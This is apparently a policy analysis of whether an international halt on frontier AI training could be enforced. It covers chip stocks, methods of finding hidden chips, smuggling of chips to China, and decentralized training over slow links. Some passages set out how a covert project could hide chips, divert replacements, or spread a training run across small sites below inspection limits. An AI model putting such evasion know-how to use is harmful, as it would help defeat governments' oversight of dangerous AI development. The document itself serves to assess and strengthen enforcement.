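The disagreement is largely about whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In a model that allows for the rising cost of frontier-scale experiments, it estimates that research labor cannot replace compute at all. If so, a thousand extra AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. But if small experiments can predict what happens in large models, labor could replace some compute, and a hidden cluster would be more useful. The paper warns that its data on wages and research compute are limited. *The Economics of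 Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that human labor could remain a bottleneck if AI can do only some parts of the research.

Scher suggests that if a halt began before anyone had built a fully automated researcher, the agreement could keep new models from becoming good at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5 percent of their training data and testing the trained models. Such tests cannot establish the most a model could do, and the limit on code would not affect models that already exist. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing an existing model. A government that stole one could continue the research on any chips that inspectors had failed to find.

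## Finding the AI chips already sold

Controlling chip factories would not affect the chips a covert project already owns. Suppose governments tracked every AI chip made after March 2026 but none of the older ones. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, put the world stock at the end of that month at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. If the stock then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 126 million in two years, and governments would be tracking 84 percent of it. The untracked chips would still amount to 20.2 million H100-equivalents, minus any that had broken. This is why Scher and colleagues look at the absolute number of untracked chips rather than their share.

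### How many chips there are, and where

Nobody has an exact count of the AI chips sold. Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates them from company accounts, analysts and press reports. It covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not gaming cards. Most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Governments could not detect a missing 1 percent by subtracting the chips they had located from such an uncertain total, so they would need the manufacturers' own records.

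The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees only weak signs of a further slowdown. If the whole stock has grown at the same rate since March 2026, it passed 30 million H100-equivalents by the autumn. At that rate, each year of delay before a halt more than doubles the number of H100-equivalents in 1 percent of the stock.

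The largest sites have grown even faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had been doubling every nine months. Since August 2024, the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count. The five largest known sites now hold almost 4.9 million H100-equivalents in total, with nearly 1.5 million at the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis.

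Sites like these are easy to find. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project had used satellite images and building permits to map 86 sites, which it estimated to hold 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Its estimate for December was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The project has so far concentrated on the United States, so much of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial data centers that nobody has tried to hide.

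The two governments that would lead MIRI's agreement have most of the chips in their own territory. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If the remaining 18 percent share also holds for the March stock, about 3.6 million H100-equivalents are in other countries, where finding them would depend on the local governments' cooperation.

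### What a missing 1 percent could do

One percent of the March stock is 202,000 H100-equivalents. With MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit numbers and half the top speed, they deliver

202,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP per second,

so they would reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for smaller shares.

| Untracked share | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) |
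|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 202,000 | 83 minutes | 29 days |
| 0.1% | 20,200 | 14 hours | 9.5 months |
| 0.01% | 2,020 | 5.8 days | 7.9 years |
| 0.001% | 202 | 58 days | 79 years |

Even a search that found 99.9 percent of the chips could leave enough to repeat one of the largest known training runs within a year, if one owner had all the missing chips and had connected them. If they were scattered among universities and small firms in groups of ten, each group would need more than three years to reach the Strict Threshold. The same number of missing chips is therefore much more dangerous if a government hid them than if thousands of small owners failed to register them, unless someone can combine the small groups through decentralized training.

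### The search, method by method

An appendix to the MIRI draft lists eleven ways to find chips. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each one is for a government searching its own territory and, separately, for other governments checking the result. The table shows the cluster sizes, in H100-equivalents, for which they rate each method very useful. "None" means they rate it somewhat useful at best. The last column lists both the limits they mention and others that follow from how the methods work.

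| Method | Very useful at home | Very useful to other governments | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | 16 and above | 16 and above | Clusters that owners or governments conceal |
| Sales and supply records | 1,000 and above | 16 and above | Smuggled or informally resold chips |
| Inspections | 100 and above | 100 and above | Sites nobody suspects |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 and above | 10,000 and above | Small clusters, chips in storage |
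| Power monitoring | None | 10,000 and above | Small clusters, chips in storage |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and above | None | Small projects with loyal staff |
| Whistleblower programs | None | 16 and above | Small projects with loyal staff |
| Storage and compensation programs | 16 to 100 | None | Owners who want to keep their chips |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 | Chips that their owners bought legally |
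| Sting operations | 16 to 100 | None | State projects |
| Tracking through chip firmware | None | None | Chips whose owners refuse the update |

The search would start with documents. Owners would have to declare every cluster above the limit, and officials would compare these declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. A company that had bought 2,000 chips and declared 500 would have to explain the difference. Scher and colleagues think even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Chips become harder to trace each time they change owners.

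The ratings for documents in international checks seem too high. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the sales records, and a government hiding chips could falsify its declarations. Records kept outside the country are better evidence. The United States could look up what Nvidia sold to Chinese customers, but it has no comparable record of the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

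Power use is harder to falsify. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply that computing equipment draws about 845 watts per H100-equivalent, so the missing 1 percent would draw about 170 megawatts before cooling if it ran in one place. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every site with unusually high consumption, including aluminum smelters, in case someone had converted one into a data center. They consider buried power lines unlikely because satellite images would have shown the digging. But a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents draws less than a megawatt, and chips stored unused draw nothing, so finding these depends on documents and on people willing to share what they know.

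Inspectors would recognize a data center once inside, but they would need a reason to visit. That reason could be a tip from equipment sellers, data center staff or the technicians who install cooling systems. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, governments could also buy the chips from their owners or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips into a monitored center. Police could pose as buyers or sellers on the black market.

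Chips could in principle report their own location, but current ones would first need new firmware, which governments might include in security updates that owners want. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that more secure monitoring hardware would take two to five years to develop. They are optimistic that governments could then retrofit it within one to two years, but only on chips they were already tracking.

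The search would look successful early because large sites hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues fitted a curve to the known sizes of AI clusters and found that governments would register most chips quickly but take much longer to register most clusters. They admit that starting with the largest clusters might give states more opportunity to hide chips. Inspectors would go to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips, but the smaller sites would still be unguarded.

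### Do hidden chips wear out?

There is little evidence on how long AI chips last. Some people expect most of a covert project's chips to fail within about five years and think it could not replace them, so they doubt the project could last. Epoch AI calls the exact figures "a matter of controversy" but thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip's life cycle is typically a few years, but that may partly reflect companies replacing working chips with more efficient ones. A covert project without a supplier would have no reason to retire working chips.

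Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' memory. If each of these faults had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would be lost each year, and 62 percent would survive for five years. The real loss was probably lower, since some faults can be repaired, but these chips were fairly new and older ones may fail more often.

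Better training methods can make up for lost chips. If a fraction s of the chips survives each year and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r, then a stock of N chips is worth

N × (s × r)^t

of today's chips after t years. If 90 percent of the chips fail within five years, s is about 0.63, so any improvement faster than 1.6-fold a year outweighs the losses. The next table gives the value of a hidden stock after five years, starting from 1. It takes threefold yearly progress as the unrestricted rate and compares it with the two slower paces of research considered earlier.

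| Chips surviving five years | Unrestricted research (3× a year) | Half the pace | One-tenth of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 151 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 122 | 7.8 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 24 | 1.6 | 0.17 |

Attrition therefore weakens a covert project only if the research ban works very well and the chips fail quickly. It also takes years, so it would not stop a project that has many chips and uses them right away. For example, the owner of the missing 1 percent of chips could match Grok 4's training run in a month.

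A careful owner could slow the losses. Working parts from broken servers can repair others, and spare chips in storage should wear less than chips that run all day. Running the chips less hard might also help, but the project would get less computation per day. The MIRI draft tries to cut off the supply of parts by forbidding anyone to salvage or resell them without permission. Governments could also buy broken chips and have them destroyed. These measures would work better on declared chips than on hidden ones, which an owner can take apart unobserved.

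A covert project could also replace failed chips by diverting new ones, because the draft lets factories keep making replacements for ageing chips in declared data centers. A project with 20,200 H100-equivalents that lost 37 percent a year, the rate at which 90 percent fail in five years, would need about 7,500 new ones annually to maintain its stock. That is less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 10 million that the industry added in 2025. The diversion would be easier to notice if governments had capped production far below that level. Scher and colleagues also consider banning new AI chips if tracking them proved infeasible. Hidden stocks could then only shrink, but the ban would also reduce the supply of chips for permitted uses.

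### Stockpiles and military sites

Barnett warns that governments may stockpile chips before a ban, and the cost would not deter a large state. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 20,200 chips would cost around $630 million and 202,000 around $6.3 billion, excluding buildings and power. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. The larger order would be about 1 percent of that and unlikely to attract much attention, especially if a company placed it on the government's behalf.

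In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet but could be built as governments came to see AI as strategically important. They want countries to start tracking chips and gathering intelligence on each other's data centers before an agreement takes effect, because governments would learn from the negotiations that a ban was coming. They suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, which would make it politically easier but leave more time for stockpiling.

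A rival would have to guess how many chips closed military sites held, even if their owner was honest. Sales records might set an upper limit on that number, but only for chips whose deliveries the rival could trace.

Inspectors could learn something about a data center without entering it. The American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch former missile factories from the perimeter and check the vehicles that left. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring a data center's power, heat and network traffic in a similar way would give some clues to its activity, but that reasonable assurance would probably also require cameras, devices on the chips or inspectors inside. A government that refused all three could still move the chips to a declared site. Barnett thinks chips in hidden facilities are easier to bring back under control than chips that have spread widely,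 if the government holding them is willing to cooperate.

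## Chip smuggling to China as evidence about a global ban

Smuggled chips are missing from many of the sales records that inspectors would use, so a halt has to allow for a black market. The best evidence about such a market comes from the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The US Commerce Department restricted exports in October 2022 and extended the rules to more chips a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Despite these controls, smugglers have probably brought several hundred thousand chips into China.

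### How many chips got through

In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year. Its 2025 report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, by Grunewald and Fist, estimated about 140,000 for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. Those inputs came largely from press reports, so the result extrapolates from known cases. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 offers of controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers claimed a combined stock of around 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist consider those claims unreliable.

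Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, though the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 60 instead of 80), and its median is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely yearly sales, and its median is 700,000.

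Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the 282,000, and prosecutors have not proved either in court. The estimates are also not independent. Epoch AI took some of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and reached a total of 452,000.

Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found further diversion in six months of government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

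The next table compares these estimates with the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft and with Colossus 2, the largest known data center. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI both convert chips to H100 equivalents using their top speed in 8-bit calculations. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about two and a half H100s.

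| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Number of 16-chip clusters | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | 6,400 | 7% |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 | 9,900 | 11% |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million | 30,000 | 32% |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 28,000 | 30% |
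| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 41,000 | 44% |

Epoch AI's central estimate of the smuggled computing power is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time and a third of China's. Under MIRI's assumptions about speed, a single owner with all of it in one place could reach the Strict Threshold in 26 minutes and match Grok 4's training run in nine days.

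### Three prosecutions

The largest case involves servers from the California company Supermicro. In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against a senior vice president, a sales manager and a contractor. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors say the men had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went on to China. The FBI says the men forged documents and set up fake equipment to pass audits. The vice president has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

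Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, became suspicious long before the charges and put a hold on shipments to the buyer. According to the indictment, the buyer could not have stored or used all the servers it bought.

The Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October 2025 as a result of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Epoch AI reads the plea deal as indicating that 1,776 H100s reached China. Those would have cost about $56 million at the 2025 price, so much of the $160 million in chips may never have arrived.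 The Dallas Express reports that authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, and that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, describes charges against two more businessmen, one in Virginia and one in New York.

Later in 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, another California company. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, when those countries did not require a license for such purchases.

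That arrest came about two years after the alleged shipments, long enough for even a 16-chip cluster to reach the Strict Threshold. Prosecutions this late may deter other smugglers but would not stop a training run.

### Prices and enforcement

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal CNAS cites, a customer in China paid $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. By comparison, the Earthmade case includes a purchase of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. The modest markup suggests that supply was fairly plentiful. CNAS also cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

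American enforcement was weak for much of this period. In 2025 BIS spent about $55 million of its $191 million budget on enforcement. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget to $313 million for 2026. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports on a bill that would pay informants a share of the resulting fines, as the American program for financial crimes does. The bill still needed House approval.

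Comparing sales records with inspections, as MIRI proposes for a halt, has already exposed one large discrepancy. Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inspected Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 or so are, and Epoch AI's model estimates that anywhere from none to all of them may have reached China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The US government added the company to a trade blacklist only in November 2026, after more than two years of investigation, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

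Much of this checking depends on companies that profit from the sales. Fifteen security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department in November 2026 to examine whether Nvidia had kept supplying customers after seeing evidence of smuggling (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia has said strict compliance is a top priority. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes that only certified distributors sell the chips and only approved logistics firms move them.

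### Rules on where chips are

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require some way of verifying that exported chips have not gone to countries such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. A chip's reply to a signal takes longer the farther away it is, so the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

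In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of that association, told him privately that the company could comply, though he has nothing from them in writing. In December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defense package, which had not yet passed. That week Nvidia said it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track their chips' location.

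The bill has gaps that would matter more under a halt. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so owners could move chips before an inspector arrived. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but these points come directly from the bill's text. The requirement applies when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already hidden in China.

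Location signals would do little to help inspectors find a chip that its owner keeps offline. But they could still notice that the chip had stopped replying, and sales records would show who bought it. Inspectors might then learn of a diversion within weeks instead of years.

A separate BIS rule took effect in November 2026. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters anywhere also need a license to supply a data center that rents a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. That is 47 times the largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored, and enough to reach the Strict Threshold in 16 days. The rule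 aims to keep China behind the United States, and that goal does not require finding every small cluster.

### Licensed sales since December 2025

Chinese companies can also buy some advanced chips legally. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, and in January the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026) describes the conditions, which include independent testing, a 25 percent tariff and a cap on exports to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States.

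Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports, using a congressional committee's figures, that by May 2026 the department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, out of 3.4 million requested. Few of them arrived at first. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, but CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that it has since stopped these shipments without giving a reason.

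China's government has restricted imports of the H200 too, because it wants companies to use domestic chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same computing speed, so this stock has nearly as much computing power as all the chips in Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate.

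Legal sales give buyers less reason to smuggle chips like the H200, but not the faster Blackwells, which remain banned. Chinese manufacturers cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The *Financial Times* found that after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months. Nvidia's withdrawal could increase smuggling again if Chinese companies cannot get enough chips any other way.

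A licensed chip is easier to find than a smuggled one because there is a record of who bought it. According to the committee's figures, Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Inspectors enforcing a halt would know which companies to ask, but they would still need delivery records, since approved chips may never have arrived. Licensed sales increase the number of chips inspectors must find, but if a ban on sales pushed the same buyers to smugglers, inspectors would have a harder search.

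### Why a global ban might leak less

Booming chip production has made smuggling easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally in 2025, only about 5 percent of that year's new supply. If governments capped production and sent new chips only to declared data centers, a loss of that size would be obvious.

The smugglers could also hide among legal buyers, because for more than two years companies in Singapore and several other countries needed no license to buy advanced chips for their data centers. Under a global ban, inspectors would check every large purchase, and a buyer without room for the servers it bought, like the one in the Supermicro indictment, would have trouble accounting for them.

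China has had little reason to help enforce American export controls aimed at it. Selling controlled chips is legal there, and sellers advertise them online. If China joined a global ban, its police could close these marketplaces and question the buyers. But reporters and researchers have learned much of what they know about smuggling from this open trade. An illegal trade would be smaller but harder to observe, so governments might detect a lower share of it.

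US support for the country's own controls has also been mixed. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued that the controls cost American companies sales and would let Chinese chips take over the market. Its case for looser rules relied on a plateau in AI progress, but models released since then have undermined that premise. A global ban would restrict sellers in both countries, so governments would have less reason to worry about losing business to foreign competitors.

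### Why a ban would have to work much better

A global ban could fail even if it leaked far fewer chips than the export controls on China. Export controls can help the United States keep its lead even if China gets some chips, but a halt has to keep every covert project too small to train a dangerous model. If a ban allowed a tenth as much leakage as the controls, 66,000 H100-equivalents would escape it. If gathered in one place, they could match the compute of Grok 4's training run in about three months. Cutting leakage to a hundredth would leave 6,600. These would need 2.4 years to match that run, but they could still reach the Strict Threshold in less than two days.

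Demand would also be stronger. Chinese companies could rent chips abroad or buy weaker ones legally, which limited what they would pay a smuggler. Under a halt, nobody could legally buy or rent chips for a forbidden training run, so the black market would be the only source. Even at ten times the 2025 price, 6,600 H100s would cost a state only about $2 billion. Such markups would give smugglers more money for bribes and make much smaller shipments worth diverting.

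Most of the chip smuggling recorded so far was done by businesses for profit, so it is weak evidence of how much a government might hide before a deal.

The smuggling evidence shows that ordinary export enforcement would be far too weak for a global ban, though it isn't enough to estimate the ban's leakage rate. A ban would need to cut leakage by a factor of a hundred or more, and governments could plausibly achieve that only by controlling both new chip production and the places where chips end up.

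### Large data centers and scattered chips

The effect of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents on a global ban would depend on where they are. Chips in a large data center are easy to find even if they arrived with false papers, and if China cooperated, they would be monitored along with the legal ones.

Some of the smuggled chips may well be in such places. Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that developers trained them on Blackwell chips. US officials have accused DeepSeek and another large Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using these chips. But the patterns don't prove smuggling, because a developer could have rented Blackwells abroad, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026.

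Owners might still hide chips from inspectors. A Chinese company that declared smuggled chips might face no penalty at home, but it could fear American sanctions if US inspectors saw them. An amnesty would remove that reason to hide chips, but it would have to cover only chips that arrived before the agreement, since otherwise it would encourage new smuggling.

Small buyers are the greater problem for a halt. Epoch AI cites a seller who told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. If those chips were H100s, a cluster of that size could reach the Strict Threshold in about 40 to 60 days. MIRI is unsure whether inspectors could find clusters this small. If only 5 percent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents went to buyers like these, they would have enough for more than 130 clusters of 250 chips. Each cluster alone would need more than 60 years to match Grok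 4's training run, but together they might do it in about six months using decentralized training.

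## Training one model across many small sites

That six-month estimate assumes that 130 separate clusters can train a model as efficiently as one data center with the same chips. The clusters would be slower, because chips training one model have to keep exchanging results, and ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data center. But since 2023 researchers have greatly reduced how much data the chips need to exchange. Public projects have already used these methods in training runs of about half of MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, though the largest models take far more compute.

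### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the usual method, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the same batch of text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of the changes needed in each weight. The groups average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and start on the next batch. According to Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to update each other several times a second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* adds that a run with more GPUs has to move more data every second.

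In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 over home internet would take about 5,000 years. The model has 671 billion weights, so exchanging gradients once would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The training run had about 235,000 updates, each requiring an exchange.

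### Local steps, rare exchanges

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, made slow links usable for training. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) used the method to train a language model on eight separate groups of chips. The model performed as well as one trained in the ordinary way, although the groups communicated 500 times less.

At the start of a round, every site has the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training text. Site m then trains alone for H steps, using fast links between its own chips, and ends up with slightly different weights, θ_m. It works out how far it has moved,

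Δ_m = θ − θ_m,

and sends only this difference. The system averages the differences from all M sites to get Δ, and makes an outer update to the shared model:

θ_new = θ − α × Δ.

If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues got much better results by adding momentum, which carries part of the updates from earlier rounds into the current one. After the update, every site loads θ_new and begins the next round.

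The drawback is that the sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), MIRI researcher Robi Rahman compares training to walking downhill. If two copies go down parallel valleys, their average may be on the hill between them.

Later versions need even less bandwidth. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues. SparseLoCo, from the company Covenant AI, sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in an update and rounds each one to two bits. It keeps whatever it leaves out and adds it to the next update.

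The table shows the saving for a model with 72 billion weights, trained across sites that exchange data every 30 steps, or every 20 minutes. Each number is 32 bits before compression.

| Method | Data each site sends in 20 minutes | Average upload speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 8.6 terabytes | 58 gigabits per second |
| Exchange every 30 steps | 288 gigabytes | 1.9 gigabits per second |
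| Exchange every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold | 2 gigabytes | 13 megabits per second |

The total saving is about 4,400-fold. An average American home can upload 57 megabits per second, so the compressed version would fit on a household connection. MIRI's draft treats servers as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, and only the first row exceeds that limit.

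### What public projects have trained

The settings in the table are those used to train Covenant-72B over the internet on volunteers' chips (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The next table compares that run with two others. The total for the Google model is an estimate from its numbers of weights and training tokens.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Total FLOP | Sites or groups | Share of 10^24 FLOP | Grok 4 used |
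|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 | 6% | 8,300 times more |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, Google | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 8 | 3% | 17,000 times more |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 on average | 48% | 1,000 times more |

Training across many sites loses efficiency when sites wait for data and when their copies of the model drift apart. INTELLECT-1 exchanged data every 100 steps and spent about 82 percent of its time computing. Covenant-72B exchanged data more often but spent 94.5 percent of its time computing, because it compressed the data heavily. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of scaling laws for DiLoCo, provides the best measurements of the loss from drift. Sevilla interprets its results to mean that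 going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one data center. The 130 clusters would need 2.6 times as much, so their run would take about 15 months instead of six. The loss from drift seems to shrink as models get larger.

Google's newest version also keeps one slow or broken site from holding up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program that accepts updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. With eight groups of chips, a 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the eight groups still did 88 percent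 of the possible work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training. During a halt, inspectors who shut down one site would therefore not stop the run.

Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. The sites had links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed available to data centers but not to most homes.

Covenant-72B is about as good as older models of its size. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6 percent after training on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, and differences in training data make the comparison rough. *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls it a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, but "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Each site that trained it had at least eight B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s,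 which is more than MIRI's draft would allow.

The paper's figures for its internet connections seem inconsistent. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, with uploads limited to 110 megabits per second and downloads to 500. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes takes more than two minutes, and downloading 16 other participants' updates takes more than eight. The reported time would make sense if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger. The training would still have happened, but it would have needed much better connections than most homes have. Rahman relied partly on this run to check his own calculations.

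### Will decentralized runs catch up?

Sevilla found that the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. He doubts that decentralized developers can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

Sevilla estimates how much decentralized training networks could grow by looking at other networks that pool many people's computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Sevilla calculates that it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training in 100 days. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum would buy enough AI chips for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. He concludes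 from these comparisons that the decentralized networks of 2025 could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

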